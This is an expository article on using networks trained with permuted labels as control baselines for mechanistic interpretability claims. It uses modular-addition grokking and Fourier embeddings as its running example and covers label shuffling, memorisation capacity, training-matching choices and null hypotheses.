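# Control networks trained on permuted labels as null baselines for interpretability claims

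## What a control model is and which claims it tests

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its answers from its weights and internal activity. Much of what the field reports consists of structure claims, which state that a trained network contains a measurable pattern because of the task it learned. Researchers can usually show that the pattern exists, but it is harder to show that the task caused it. They use control networks to test this causal claim. A control network has the same design and training recipe as the network under study (the real-task network), but it trains on altered data. Researchers compute one number, the structure score, in the same way on both networks and compare the results. If the altered data no longer contain the task's rule and the control network scores just as high, the network did not have to learn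 the task to develop the pattern.

### Addition on a circle

The standard example is a small network that learns modular addition, written a + b mod p, which gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock, where p = 12, five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*). In the best-known experiment, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of today's language models, with p = 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*).

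Such a network receives a and b as symbols, with no indication that 7 lies between 6 and 8 or that 0 is next to 112. The first layer replaces each symbol with a list of 128 adjustable values, called the number's embedding. These values start random, so any systematic order among the embeddings must arise during training.

A Fourier transform brings that order out. Take one of the 128 positions and write down its value for 0, then for 1, and so on up to 112. The transform rewrites this string of 113 values as a sum of waves, each of which completes a whole number k of cycles over the string. That number is the wave's frequency, and for p = 113 there are 56 to tell apart. A string of random values contains a little of every frequency. Nanda and colleagues found appreciable strength at only six of the 56, and the later layers made significant use of five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Now, a cosine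 and a sine wave of the same frequency together give the number n the coordinates

cos(2πkn/p), sin(2πkn/p)

and these mark a point on a circle at the angle 2πkn/p. To report that the embeddings are sparse in Fourier terms is therefore to report that the network arranges its numbers on a few circles.

The arrangement is useful because it turns adding numbers into adding angles. With w = 2πk/p, the identities for the sine and cosine of a sum give cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) from the coordinates of a and b. The network can then score every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly. At k = 14, a candidate eight places from the right answer still scores 0.998, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990, so summing over several frequencies gives the right answer a clearly higher score than the others.

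Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, constructed cosine weights by hand that solve the task in a two-layer network, and found that training produces weights very close to them. In the two-layer networks of *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), each neuron settles on one frequency. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, attribute the waves that training finds to the data. In modular addition, the statistical relationships between inputs and answers have the form of cyclic shifts, and a Fourier transform splits these shifts into separate frequencies, which then develop almost independently. If this explanation is right, the circles depend on the rule in the data, and a network trained on data without the rule should lack them.

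### Memorisation and grokking

A network can also reach the right answers without a rule. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800. A network of this size can memorise these pairs, which means fitting each label individually without a rule that carries over to new examples. Memorisation is enough for full accuracy, meaning a correct answer on every training example, but full accuracy implies nothing about the pairs that the researchers held out of training.

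In the run that Nanda and colleagues analyse most closely, the network memorised its training data during the first 1,400 epochs (passes through that data) and performed poorly on the held-out pairs. The Fourier mechanism formed between then and about epoch 9,400, although held-out performance barely changed. Over the next few thousand epochs, weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights, removed the memorised answers, and held-out accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. This sudden rise, long after the network has fitted its training set, is called grokking.

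The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, tracked the circles through training by measuring how unequal the frequencies were in strength. It is low when all frequencies are about equally strong and high when a few dominate. It stayed fairly flat during memorisation and rose sharply in the last phase. Gromov also saw no periodic structure while his networks were only overfitting.

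### The question that calls for a control

This history cannot serve as the control. The generalising network has clear circles and the memorising one does not, but they are the same network at different ages, and the older one has undergone thousands more epochs of weight decay, so the difference cannot be attributed to the rule alone. Pearce and colleagues also report a counterexample to the pairing of circles with generalisation: a small network, trained without weight decay, that begins to generalise and then falls back to memorising with periodic embeddings.

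The data can also carry structure that has nothing to do with the sum. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes networks that learn arithmetic modulo 9,973 from examples in a fixed order. When that order had a regular stride of 99, the strongest frequencies in the embeddings were multiples of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. With a fixed random order, frequencies specific to that order replaced the multiples of 101. Since the task was the same in both cases, these results show at least that the task alone does not determine which frequencies a network uses. Nanda and colleagues found similar variation on a smaller scale in four repeat runs that differed from the main run only in the seed, the random number that fixes a network's initial weights and data order. Each run had its own set of three or four key frequencies. This variation is compatible with a general claim that networks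 use sparse frequencies, but not with a claim that they all use a particular one, such as frequency 14.

Nanda and colleagues call the periodicity "unlikely to occur by chance", and nobody would expect it from random weights. They also show that the network relies on the waves, since removing the key frequencies from its output reduces performance to chance. Neither finding shows whether the addition rule was needed to produce the waves, or whether the same score would appear in a network that fitted its data equally well but had no rule to learn.

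### Shuffling and renaming a small table

Addition modulo 5 is small enough to show how to build a control network's data. Its table has 25 cells, and each answer from 0 to 4 appears in five of them. One way to alter the table is to shuffle all 25 answers among the cells. Another is to rename the answers, so that every 0 becomes 3, every 1 becomes 0, every 2 becomes 4, every 3 becomes 1 and every 4 becomes 2.

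| a | True answers for b = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Shuffled answers | Renamed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 2 3 4 | 3 1 4 4 0 | 3 0 4 1 2 |
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 0 | 2 0 3 1 2 | 0 4 1 2 3 |
| 2 | 2 3 4 0 1 | 4 3 0 2 1 | 4 1 2 3 0 |
| 3 | 3 4 0 1 2 | 0 1 3 4 2 | 1 2 3 0 4 |
| 4 | 4 0 1 2 3 | 1 4 3 0 2 | 2 3 0 4 1 |

The shuffled table still has five of each answer, so a network gains as much as before from the answer frequencies. Each cell has a 5 in 25 chance of getting its original answer back, so five cells are correct on average, and this shuffle has exactly five. (The expected share of correct cells is 1 in p, so it falls below one per cent at p = 113.) The shuffle removes any help that one cell gives in predicting another. In the true table the pairs 0 + 1, 1 + 0, 2 + 4, 3 + 3 and 4 + 2 all share the answer 1; after the shuffle their answers are 1, 2, 1, 4 and 3. A shuffle is very unlikely in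 practice to restore the rule by accident, because only 120 of the roughly 620 trillion distinct ways to arrange five copies of each of five answers in 25 cells give the addition table with its answers possibly renamed.

Every cell in the renamed table is wrong, but the underlying rule is intact. The five pairs that now share the answer 0 also shared an answer before the renaming. A network that groups the pairs correctly only has to attach new names at the end. Gromov's hand-made solution shows how. Its output weight for answer q follows the wave cos(2πkq/p + φ), where φ is a fixed offset. If F is the renaming, we replace q in that formula with F⁻¹(q), the old name of the answer, and leave the input weights unchanged.

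Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, state the corresponding fact about training. Write S for the training data, σ for a renaming and A(S) for the function that training produces. For several common optimisers, among them Adam and gradient descent with momentum,

A(σ(S)) = σ ∘ A(S)

or, in words, training on renamed labels yields the original function with its outputs renamed. Where training involves randomness, the two sides agree in distribution. The result requires the final-layer weights to start as independent draws from one distribution, so that no answer has a head start. It concerns functions and not embeddings, but the same symmetry ought to extend to the embeddings, because exchanging rows of the output matrix disturbs no other weight. One exception matters in practice. If a network uses the same matrix to read numbers in and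 to write answers out, new names for the answers do disturb the input side. Nanda and colleagues kept the two matrices separate.

A renamed-label control therefore cannot test whether the addition rule produced the circles in the input embeddings. The network can still learn the rule, so the circles should return at full strength, and a high score would not be evidence against the task having produced them. Renaming can test claims about the order or meaning of the outputs, such as the claim that the output weights for 3 and 4 are related because 3 and 4 are neighbours. However, if the renaming only adds a constant to every answer, or multiplies every answer by a constant, modulo p, the waves in the output weights remain single waves. Twenty of the 120 renamings modulo 5 are of this kind, though the one in the table is not. For the same reason, *ReplayLens* (2026), a work on how AI agents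 use records of past outcomes, runs a training-label permutation and a global renaming as separate tests. It treats the renaming as a test of equivariance, that is, of whether outputs change in step with the names.

Renaming can also lower the score without making the mechanism any less regular. Output weights that follow F⁻¹(q) appear irregular in a Fourier transform taken over the answers in numerical order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the same problem in a network that multiplies modulo 113, whose embeddings appear dense in the ordinary Fourier transform but sparse in the version suited to multiplication. A low score on a control can therefore mean either that the structure is absent or that it is present in an order the score does not measure.

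### Four comparisons

Training a network on the shuffled table gives a permuted-label control. This is the most common kind of task-destroyed control, which is any control network whose training data no longer contain the task's rule. One could also fill each cell with a random number. Gromov notes that the overwhelming majority of the 5²⁵ tables this could produce cannot be grokked. Shuffling has the advantage of keeping the count of each answer fixed. Two other comparisons often have similar names, but neither involves training a second network.

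| Comparison | What the researcher alters | What the researcher retrains | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted-label control | The pairing of labels with examples, by shuffling | The whole network | Inputs, label counts, design, training recipe |
| Renamed-label control | The name of each class, consistently | The whole network | Inputs, the rule, design, training recipe |
| Untrained control | The weights, which are random | Nothing | Design, the inputs used for scoring |
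| Probe control | The labels given to the probe, by shuffling | The probe only | The network and its activations |

Only the permuted-label control addresses the question about circles, and only if the network fits its shuffled labels. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, build one for modular addition by permuting the training labels and leaving the held-out labels true. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows why the fit matters. It measures how much a network's internal division of its inputs reveals about their true classes. A wide network scored 2.535 bits after training on true labels and 2.433 after training on permuted ones, out of a possible 2.639. A narrow network's score fell further, from 1.949 to 1.411. This is good evidence that a high score does not require learned classes. But the permuted networks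 got only 20.8 and 22.5 per cent of their own training labels right, so the experiment does not show what a network that had memorised its labels would score.

An untrained control rules out fewer explanations than a control trained on permuted labels. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) includes an untrained control for the task of summing four numbers modulo 47. For each neuron, it compares the largest share of Fourier power at any one frequency in a randomly initialised network with the same quantity after training, which is almost 1 for every neuron. The contrast shows that the architecture and random initialisation aren't enough to produce this result, but training on any data might still produce it.

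A probe is a small model that predicts a label from a network's activations. In a probe control, the network stays fixed while the probe trains on shuffled labels, which shows how well the probe can do through its own flexibility. The control therefore tests claims about what a probe can read from a network, but not claims about how training shaped the network. A control's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. For example, the "label-permutation null" in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) shuffles the labels on links between genes after the model has been trained, so it is not a permuted-label control as the table defines it.

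### Null hypotheses and p-values

Each comparison tests a null hypothesis, the assumption that the claimed effect is absent. For the permuted-label control, the null hypothesis is that networks trained on the true labels score no higher than networks trained on shuffled ones. For the untrained control, it is that the same analysis would find as much in a random network, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls randomised computation. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) states the null hypothesis of its probe control as "no relationship between labels and representations". It shuffles the feature dimensions instead for scores that measure whether a coding direction carries over between conditions. A null baseline has to remove what the score measures and as little else as possible.

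Each shuffle of the labels gives a slightly different control score, and the spread of scores over many shuffles is the null distribution. The p-value is the proportion of that distribution at or above the score observed with the real labels. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests a probe that reads a two-way dementia diagnosis from a model's representations of brain recordings. The probe scored 0.670, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.517 and the standard deviation 0.106, and the p-value was 0.0990. If the labels were unrelated to the recordings, a score at least as high as the probe's would still occur about one time in ten. Researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05, so the result does not count as established under the protocol. The p-value measures how unusual the observed score would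 be if the null hypothesis were true, not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

The convention also fails if one applies it many times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in the brain scan of a dead salmon. The paper shows the same problem in a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. It tests many components of the model's activity against the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and some pass the 0.05 threshold, as some will by chance when enough are tested. A standard correction for the number of tests would probably remove these findings.

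Researchers therefore need a null criterion, a rule for how far the real-task networks must exceed the controls for the claim to stand, and it is best to set this rule before seeing any scores. The study of biological models, which counts the choice of null among its most consequential decisions, uses a strict criterion in its final audit. The observed score must exceed the 95th percentile of each family of nulls the study ran.

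## How a network is trained to full accuracy on relabelled data

A permuted-label control can go wrong in two ways before anyone computes a score. The network may fail to fit its shuffled labels, in which case it has learned little and is likely to score low, making the structure claim look better supported than it is. The shuffle may also leave the task's rule in the data. The network can then still learn the rule and is likely to score high, which makes a sound claim look false.

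### The procedure

For addition modulo 113, with 30 per cent of the table as training data, the work has five steps.

1. Fix the structure score, the null criterion and the training recipe. For the circles, the score could be the Gini coefficient of the frequency strengths in the input embeddings. The recipe covers the width, optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs and the accuracy at which a network counts as trained.
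2. Shuffle the labels of the 3,830 training pairs, using a different seed from the one that sets the initial weights, and save the result.
3. Train a network of the same architecture, from random weights, on the saved labels until it reaches the stated accuracy.
4. Verify that the relation between inputs and labels is gone, both in the saved labels and in the trained network's answers on held-out pairs.
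5. Run the same scoring code on the real-task network and the control.

It is best to start by writing down the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them, as Baygorrea and Gomes did in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026). They trained networks on images of handwritten digits with altered labels, and fixed ten hypotheses with decision criteria before the main runs. Five hypotheses held and four failed. The tenth could not be tested because it concerned networks that had fitted 99.9 per cent of their altered labels, and no network reached that level under the planned recipe.

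The saved labels must stay the same in every epoch. If the researcher reshuffled them each epoch, the network would have nothing stable to memorise and could at best learn how common each answer is. A separate seed for the relabelling lets the researcher change the labels while keeping the same initial weights, which is useful because a single relabelling may be unrepresentative. Baygorrea and Gomes tied the two seeds together in most of their runs, so they could not separate the seeds' effects in those runs. In nine further runs, they paired each of three relabellings with each of three sets of initial weights.

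The accuracy threshold needs a definition too. On 3,830 examples, a threshold of 99 per cent allows 38 wrong answers and one of 99.9 per cent allows three. How accuracy is measured also matters if the recipe includes dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how quickly small transformers fit random data, scoring accuracy during each epoch with dropout on. When the same networks were scored after each epoch with dropout off, they reached the threshold two to fourteen times sooner.

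### Why the control has to fit its labels

Suppose a real-task network answers all its training examples correctly and a control answers only a fifth of them correctly. The networks differ both in whether their data contained a rule and in whether training succeeded, so either difference could explain a low score for the control on an interpretability measure. The control's weights may still be close to their random starting values, in which case the comparison shows little more than a comparison with an untrained network would.

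A high score from the same control counts against the claim however badly the network fitted its labels, as with the wide ReLU network described earlier. Full accuracy therefore matters most when the researcher hopes for a low control score, as is usually the case. In the best-known test of saliency maps, which mark the pixels a classifier relies on, the control network must reach more than 95 per cent training accuracy.

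### Early evidence that networks can fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that the standard image classifiers of the time could fit labels with no rule behind them. The paper was about generalisation, or why networks do well on new images. If a network can fit any labels at all, a lack of flexibility in its design cannot explain why it generalises. Zhang and colleagues altered the data in five ways, which differ a good deal in how much of the task they destroy.

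| Alteration | Change to the data | What is left of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Partly corrupted labels | Each label became a random class with a set probability | The rule, weakened by wrong labels |
| Random labels | Every label became a random class | Nothing beyond chance |
| Shuffled pixels | All images had their pixels rearranged in the same way | All of it, in rearranged images |
| Random pixels | Each image had its pixels rearranged in its own way | Whatever an image's mix of colours reveals about its class |
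| Gaussian noise | Random pixels with the data set's mean and variance replaced each image | Nothing beyond chance |

Shuffling the pixels the same way in every image resembles a renamed-label control, except that it changes the inputs instead of the labels. A network whose first layer connects every pixel to every neuron can learn from the shuffled images as well as from the originals, so shuffling would not work as a task-destroyed control for such a network.

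On CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, five networks reached between 99.34 and 100 per cent training accuracy on random labels. Their test accuracy was between 9.78 and 10.61 per cent, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The same networks reached between 50.51 and 85.75 per cent test accuracy when trained on true labels with the same settings. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, one network fitted 95.20 per cent of its random labels without any change to the settings.

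Zhang and colleagues report that training time rose "only by a small constant factor". A later retrospective, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, puts the factor at 1.5 to 3.5. The learning-rate schedule stayed the same, and once a network began to fit the random labels it converged quickly.

Most of these runs had no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation (random crops and similar changes to the images). With weight decay, most of the networks still fitted random labels on CIFAR10, but AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered training accuracy from 95.20 to 87.81 per cent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the fits with such measures as extremely good in most cases, though not necessarily near-perfect. Such fits are enough for an argument about generalisation, but a control network with 87.81 per cent accuracy would leave some 156,000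 images unfitted.

Zhang and colleagues also drew new labels at random instead of shuffling the existing ones, so the label counts stayed the same only on average. With 5,000 images per class, the counts vary by about 70, which hardly matters. With 3,830 sums and 113 possible answers, each answer has about 34 examples, and drawing new labels would typically change that number by about six.

### How many labels a network can store

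Rough arithmetic shows in advance whether a network is large enough to memorise its labels. If it answers every training example correctly, anyone who has the weights and the inputs can recover all the labels, so the weights must hold at least as much information as the labels do. A random choice among 113 answers carries log₂(113) ≈ 6.82 bits. A random table therefore holds

12,769 × log₂(113) ≈ 87,000 bits

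and a 30 per cent training split about 26,000. A shuffle of the whole table holds some 500 bits fewer, because its answer counts are known in advance.

Researchers estimate how much a network can store by training it on larger and larger random datasets until the amount it memorises stops growing. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-style transformers store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Song and Ye used a similar method on small transformers built for modular arithmetic, trained with strong weight decay and dropout, and found about 0.785 bits per parameter.

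Song and Ye's networks have 32d² + (2p + 9)d parameters, where the width d is the length of each embedding. With this formula, both rates can be converted into a minimum width for p = 113.

| Random labels to memorise | Bits | Parameters at 0.785 bits each | Width | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent split | 26,100 | 33,300 | 29 | 7,300 | 12 |
| Whole table | 87,100 | 110,900 | 56 | 24,200 | 25 |

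A network of width 128 in this family has about 554,000 parameters. Even at the lower rate, the training split would take up only 6 per cent of its capacity.

The two rates differ more than fourfold, perhaps partly because measured capacity depends on how long the network trains. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a more extreme case for adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing language model. For several models, the adapter's measured capacity for random text was zero on the largest data set after 16,000 steps. The adapters had learned something about random text in general, but no single sequence well enough to count, so capacity estimates of this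 kind are lower bounds.

Having enough capacity also doesn't mean that a network will fit its labels quickly. Song and Ye found that the epochs needed to fit random data followed one curve across their data sets:

epochs ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11 f)

Here f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the labels take up. At f = 0.06, as for the network of width 128, the formula gives about 24 epochs. At f = 0.5 it gives about 3,100, even though the network has twice the capacity it needs. Small networks probably take longer than the formula gives, because the fit leaves out about a quarter of the 4,400 runs, which did not reach 99 per cent accuracy within 5,000 epochs. The curve can guide the choice of a width with spare capacity, but it is specific to one training recipe and to random inputs as well as random labels, and Song and Ye caution that data with equal information need not be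 equally hard to fit.

After 200 epochs, the digit networks of Baygorrea and Gomes had also fallen short of full accuracy, memorising 88 per cent of shuffled labels and 86 per cent of redrawn ones. Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. Random labels for 60,000 images in ten classes contain about 199,000 bits, or 0.3 bits for each of the network's 669,706 parameters. Both published capacity rates are well above that, although they were measured on transformers and this was a plain fully connected network.

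A network trained on the real task can need less capacity than its control, because a rule takes less capacity to store than a list of answers. For modular division with p = 113, the smallest networks Song and Ye found that solved both the training and held-out examples were slightly smaller than the estimated size needed to memorise the training labels. If a researcher picks the smallest network that learns the real task, a control of the same size may therefore be unable to reach full accuracy.

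### When the control does not fit

The usual remedies for a network that falls short of full accuracy on relabelled data are more training steps, a wider network and less weight decay. Each creates a new difference between the control and the real-task network.

Training for more steps is the mildest change, but it also exposes the control to more weight decay and gives any slow process more time to act. In the modular addition run described earlier, the circles formed thousands of epochs after the network had fitted its training data. If the control needs 20,000 epochs and the real-task network stopped at 10,000, structure in the control might come from the longer training.

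A wider network has more capacity and fits random data sooner, but width can also change the score. For instance, a score that counts how many dimensions the embeddings use has a higher maximum in a wider network.

Reducing weight decay is often the most effective remedy, as the AlexNet and ImageNet results suggest, and in modular arithmetic strong weight decay can prevent memorisation altogether. But it is also the remedy that most damages the comparison when weight decay may itself have caused the structure. If the real-task network has circles and strong weight decay, and the control has neither, nobody can tell whether the missing rule or the missing weight decay made the difference. Changing the optimiser raises a similar problem, because different optimisers can reach different solutions to the same data, although Baygorrea and Gomes obtained networks that fitted at least 99.9 per cent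 of their altered labels when they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent.

The researcher can retrain the real-task network with the same new width, step count or weight decay as the control, and compute its score again. Zhang and colleagues included true-label runs without weight decay or random crops, which makes this comparison possible for their results. Sometimes the retrained real-task network loses the structure, as might happen with a network that never groks without weight decay. No single recipe then produces both the structure and a fitted control. The researcher can still report a control with the original recipe that did not fit and a control with an altered recipe that did. If both score low, the claim is better supported than it would be by either result alone, though a true match is still missing.

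### Matching on steps, accuracy, loss or weight norm

Even with identical recipes, someone has to decide at which point in training to compare the two networks. There are four common choices.

| Match on | What the two networks share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The number of updates, and so the exposure to weight decay | Accuracy, loss, size of the weights |
| Accuracy | The share of training examples answered correctly | Training time, confidence, size of the weights |
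| Loss | The average penalty on the training examples | Training time, size of the weights, which examples remain hard |
| Weight norm | The overall size of the weights | Training time, accuracy, loss |

Accuracy depends only on how many answers are right, while the loss also depends on how confident the network is. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss on one example is −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that gives every right answer a probability of 0.51 has full accuracy and a loss of 0.67. Raising that probability to 0.99 lowers the loss to 0.01 without changing the accuracy. Since random labels usually take longer to fit, a control that has just reached full accuracy may be much less confident than a real-task network that reached it much earlier in training.

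The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. According to one account of grokking, summarised by Song and Ye, a network needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs from a general rule than from memorised answers, so weight decay favours the rule. If that is right, a control with the same loss as the real-task network will tend to have a larger weight norm, and shrinking its weights to match will raise its loss, so researchers can't match the two networks on both loss and weight norm.

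Whether to match the control to the original network on weight norm or on training steps should depend on the score. If the score grows with the size of the weights, the networks need to be matched on norm, or the score corrected for it. The Gini coefficient doesn't change when every frequency strength is multiplied by the same factor, so differences in norm affect it less. Matching training steps matters more for structure that develops slowly. In either case, the control must still reach full accuracy.

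Networks matched on accuracy can also differ greatly in how long they have trained. Song and Ye stopped their random-label runs as soon as training accuracy reached 99 per cent, but continued their arithmetic runs until held-out accuracy also reached 99 per cent. This suited their aim of timing the two processes, but anyone comparing circles in the final networks would be comparing a network that had just finished memorising with one that might have trained far longer. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving both networks at regular intervals, then comparing their scores when each first reaches full accuracy and again after equal numbers of steps.

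### When relabelling leaves the rule in place

In addition modulo p, shuffling the labels leaves only about 1 in p correct, but in other tasks the share can be much higher. If class i makes up a share qᵢ of the data, the expected share of labels that stay correct is the sum of the qᵢ². That is 10 per cent for ten balanced classes, 50 per cent for two balanced classes, and 82 per cent for two classes in a ratio of nine to one.

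With two balanced classes, a full shuffle of a large data set leaves about half of the labels right, which is no better than guessing, so it removes the rule. Partial shuffles and shuffles of small data sets can leave some of the rule in place. Baygorrea and Gomes note that when a share ρ of the labels is redrawn among N classes, only a share ρ(N − 1)/N of all labels is expected to change. Redrawing a fifth of the labels in a two-class problem is therefore expected to make only a tenth of all labels wrong. In a set of 20 examples, ten per class, about 9 per cent of full shuffles leave at least 14 labels right. Another 9 per cent leave at least 14 wrong, which preserves the rule just as well with the class names swapped. With 2,000 examples, the share of right labels usually stays within about two percentage points of half.

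Forcing every label to be wrong makes a worse control than shuffling, because the labels carry more information about the true class. With two classes, it only swaps the class names and leaves the rule intact. With ten, each label still rules out one class, the true one, which is worth log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.15 bits, or 4.6 per cent of the information in a true label. Baygorrea and Gomes found that networks trained on always-wrong labels learned which answer to avoid and scored 0.5 per cent on test images, far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The networks' test predictions carried 4.0 per cent of the maximum possible information about the true class, compared with 0.2 per cent after training on shuffled or redrawn labels. The always-wrong labels were also easier to memorise, at 96 per cent.

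Relabelling can also fail on sequence data by leaving most of the labels unchanged. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) describes a withdrawn finding about networks that label every position in a stretch of simulated genome. As the task became harder, a measure of how widely class information spreads across the network's channels seemed to rise from 33.7 to 40.0 and then collapse to 25.5. To test this, Tian applied a circular shift, which moves each sequence's labels along by some number of places and wraps the end round to the front. The shift turns AAABB into BAAAB, so it keeps the long runs of equal labels while breaking their alignment with the input. But it has no effect on a sequence with a single label throughout, and 74 per cent of the sequences were like this. Overall, the shift altered 8.9 per cent of positions. The null scores agreed closely with the observed ones because the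 labels had barely changed, so the agreement was not the strong evidence against the finding that it appeared to be.

Tian then took labels from an independent simulation of the same difficulty, which had the same kinds of runs but no connection to the network's activity. The measure now fell from 46.2 on the easiest task to 23.0 on the hardest, so most of the apparent collapse appeared even with unrelated labels. The observed value did not exceed the null by more than 0.9 of the null's spread at any of the eight difficulty levels. Both tests recomputed a statistic on a fixed network, so neither was a permuted-label control. A network trained on the shifted labels would have had the same problem, because almost all of its training data would have been correct.

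### Checks on the labels and on the trained network

A researcher would detect the circular shift by counting changes in the saved labels. The researcher records the share of labels that changed and the number of sequences, or other natural groups, that did not change at all, then compares the share with the one expected from the class proportions. Randomly reassigning two balanced labels should change about half of the positions, so 8.9 per cent is a clear warning. For small two-class data sets, the share of changed labels also shows whether a shuffle left too many labels right or too many wrong.

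A table of old labels against new ones shows whether the labels were properly shuffled. A high count of changed labels does not, because renaming the classes can also change every label. After a proper shuffle, the examples in each old class are spread over the new classes in proportion to the sizes of the new classes. After a renaming, each old class goes to a single new one. If the relabelling always assigned a wrong label, the diagonal of the table is empty.

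Modular addition allows a more direct test of the rule. Adding one to a and subtracting one from b leaves the sum unchanged, so the cells (a, b) and (a + 1, b − 1) always have the same answer in the true table. They still match after any renaming of the answers, but after a shuffle of the whole table they should match in about 0.9 per cent of cases.

The last check is to measure the trained control's accuracy against the true held-out labels, which should be at chance. A result well below chance is as much of a warning as one above it, as the 0.5 per cent result with always-wrong labels shows. In a two-class problem, this check would also reveal swapped class names. With more classes, the researcher should tabulate the control's held-out answers against the true classes, because a network that has learned the rule under new names can score zero while sorting every example correctly.

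Baygorrea and Gomes also test whether the network has memorised its particular labels. Among examples of the same true class, they measure how much information the predictions contain about the altered labels, then shuffle those labels within the class and measure again. On training data, the value for the unshuffled labels exceeded the 99th percentile of the shuffled values at 99 per cent of the epochs checked after memorisation began. On held-out images with freshly drawn altered labels, it did not exceed the 95th percentile at 93 per cent of the epochs checked, roughly as expected if the network had nothing general to learn from its labels.

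## What a difference from the control shows, and what it leaves open

If both networks have fitted their labels, the shuffle has passed its checks, and the real-task network has the higher score, the researcher can conclude that the labels affected the score. The researcher needs further evidence to conclude that the real-task network has circles because it learned to add.

### The null hypothesis in symbols

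Write D for the training data, s for the seed and A for the training recipe, so that A(D, s) is the trained network and T(A(D, s)) is its structure score. If π is a random shuffle of the labels and πD is the shuffled data, the null hypothesis is

T(A(D, s)) and T(A(πD, s)) have the same distribution

where s varies on both sides and π varies on the right. The researcher changed only the labels and chose the change at random, so rejecting this hypothesis supports a causal conclusion: with this recipe and these inputs, the labelling affects the score. Strictly, the hypothesis is also false if the controls have the same average score but vary more. A structure claim needs a higher score, so the test should compare averages or some other measure of level.

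A difference from the control supports only a narrow conclusion. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* reports such a difference on one set of brain recordings, where a probe scored 0.793 with the real labels and averaged 0.502 with shuffled ones. The paper appropriately treats this as evidence of label dependence for that representation and that probe, not as a causal result about a wider population.

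Rejecting the null also doesn't show that the network uses the structure, since later layers might ignore it. Nanda and colleagues tested for use separately, by removing the key frequencies from the network's output. Tang and colleagues' experiments show why a separate test is needed. They applied persistent homology, which measures how clearly a cloud of points forms loops, to the embeddings of networks learning modular addition. In their transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the matching changes in topology. The loops therefore probably didn't drive the improvement, although the embeddings may have begun to help before the measure detected a loop. In their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), or plain fully connected networks, the two changes happened at about the same time.

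Rejecting the null also does not show that only this task produces the structure. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so the comparison gives no information about networks that learn a different rule.

### Four patterns of scores

Adding an untrained control separates the effect of training from the effect of the network's design and random starting weights. Four patterns of scores are then the most interesting.

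| Real-task | Permuted-label | Untrained | What the pattern supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The relation between inputs and labels affects the score | Whether the rule, generalisation in general, weight size or training length is responsible |
| High | High | Low | Training produces the structure without the rule | Whether it comes from the inputs, the optimiser or the fitting of labels |
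| High | High | High | The design, the starting weights or the score itself accounts for the high value | Whether training changes something that the score misses |
| Low | High | Low | Fitting labels without a rule produces the structure | Whether memorisation itself, larger weights or longer training is responsible |

If a structure scores high both in the network trained on true labels and in the one trained on permuted labels, the task's rule wasn't needed to produce it, but the structure may still be useful. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that image networks trained on random labels with data augmentation learn useful features in all but their last layers. A network can learn the structure of the images themselves whatever the labels are.

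Real scores often fall between these patterns. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) compares an untrained network with networks trained on handwritten digits, using either true or shuffled labels. Training accuracy exceeds 99 per cent with both sets of labels. The scores describe the eigenvalues of the first layer's weights, which measure how strongly the layer acts in different directions.

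| Score | Untrained | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-spacing ratio (how regular the gaps between eigenvalues are) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Outlier fraction (eigenvalues outside the range expected of random weights) | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail exponent (lower when very large eigenvalues are more common) | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
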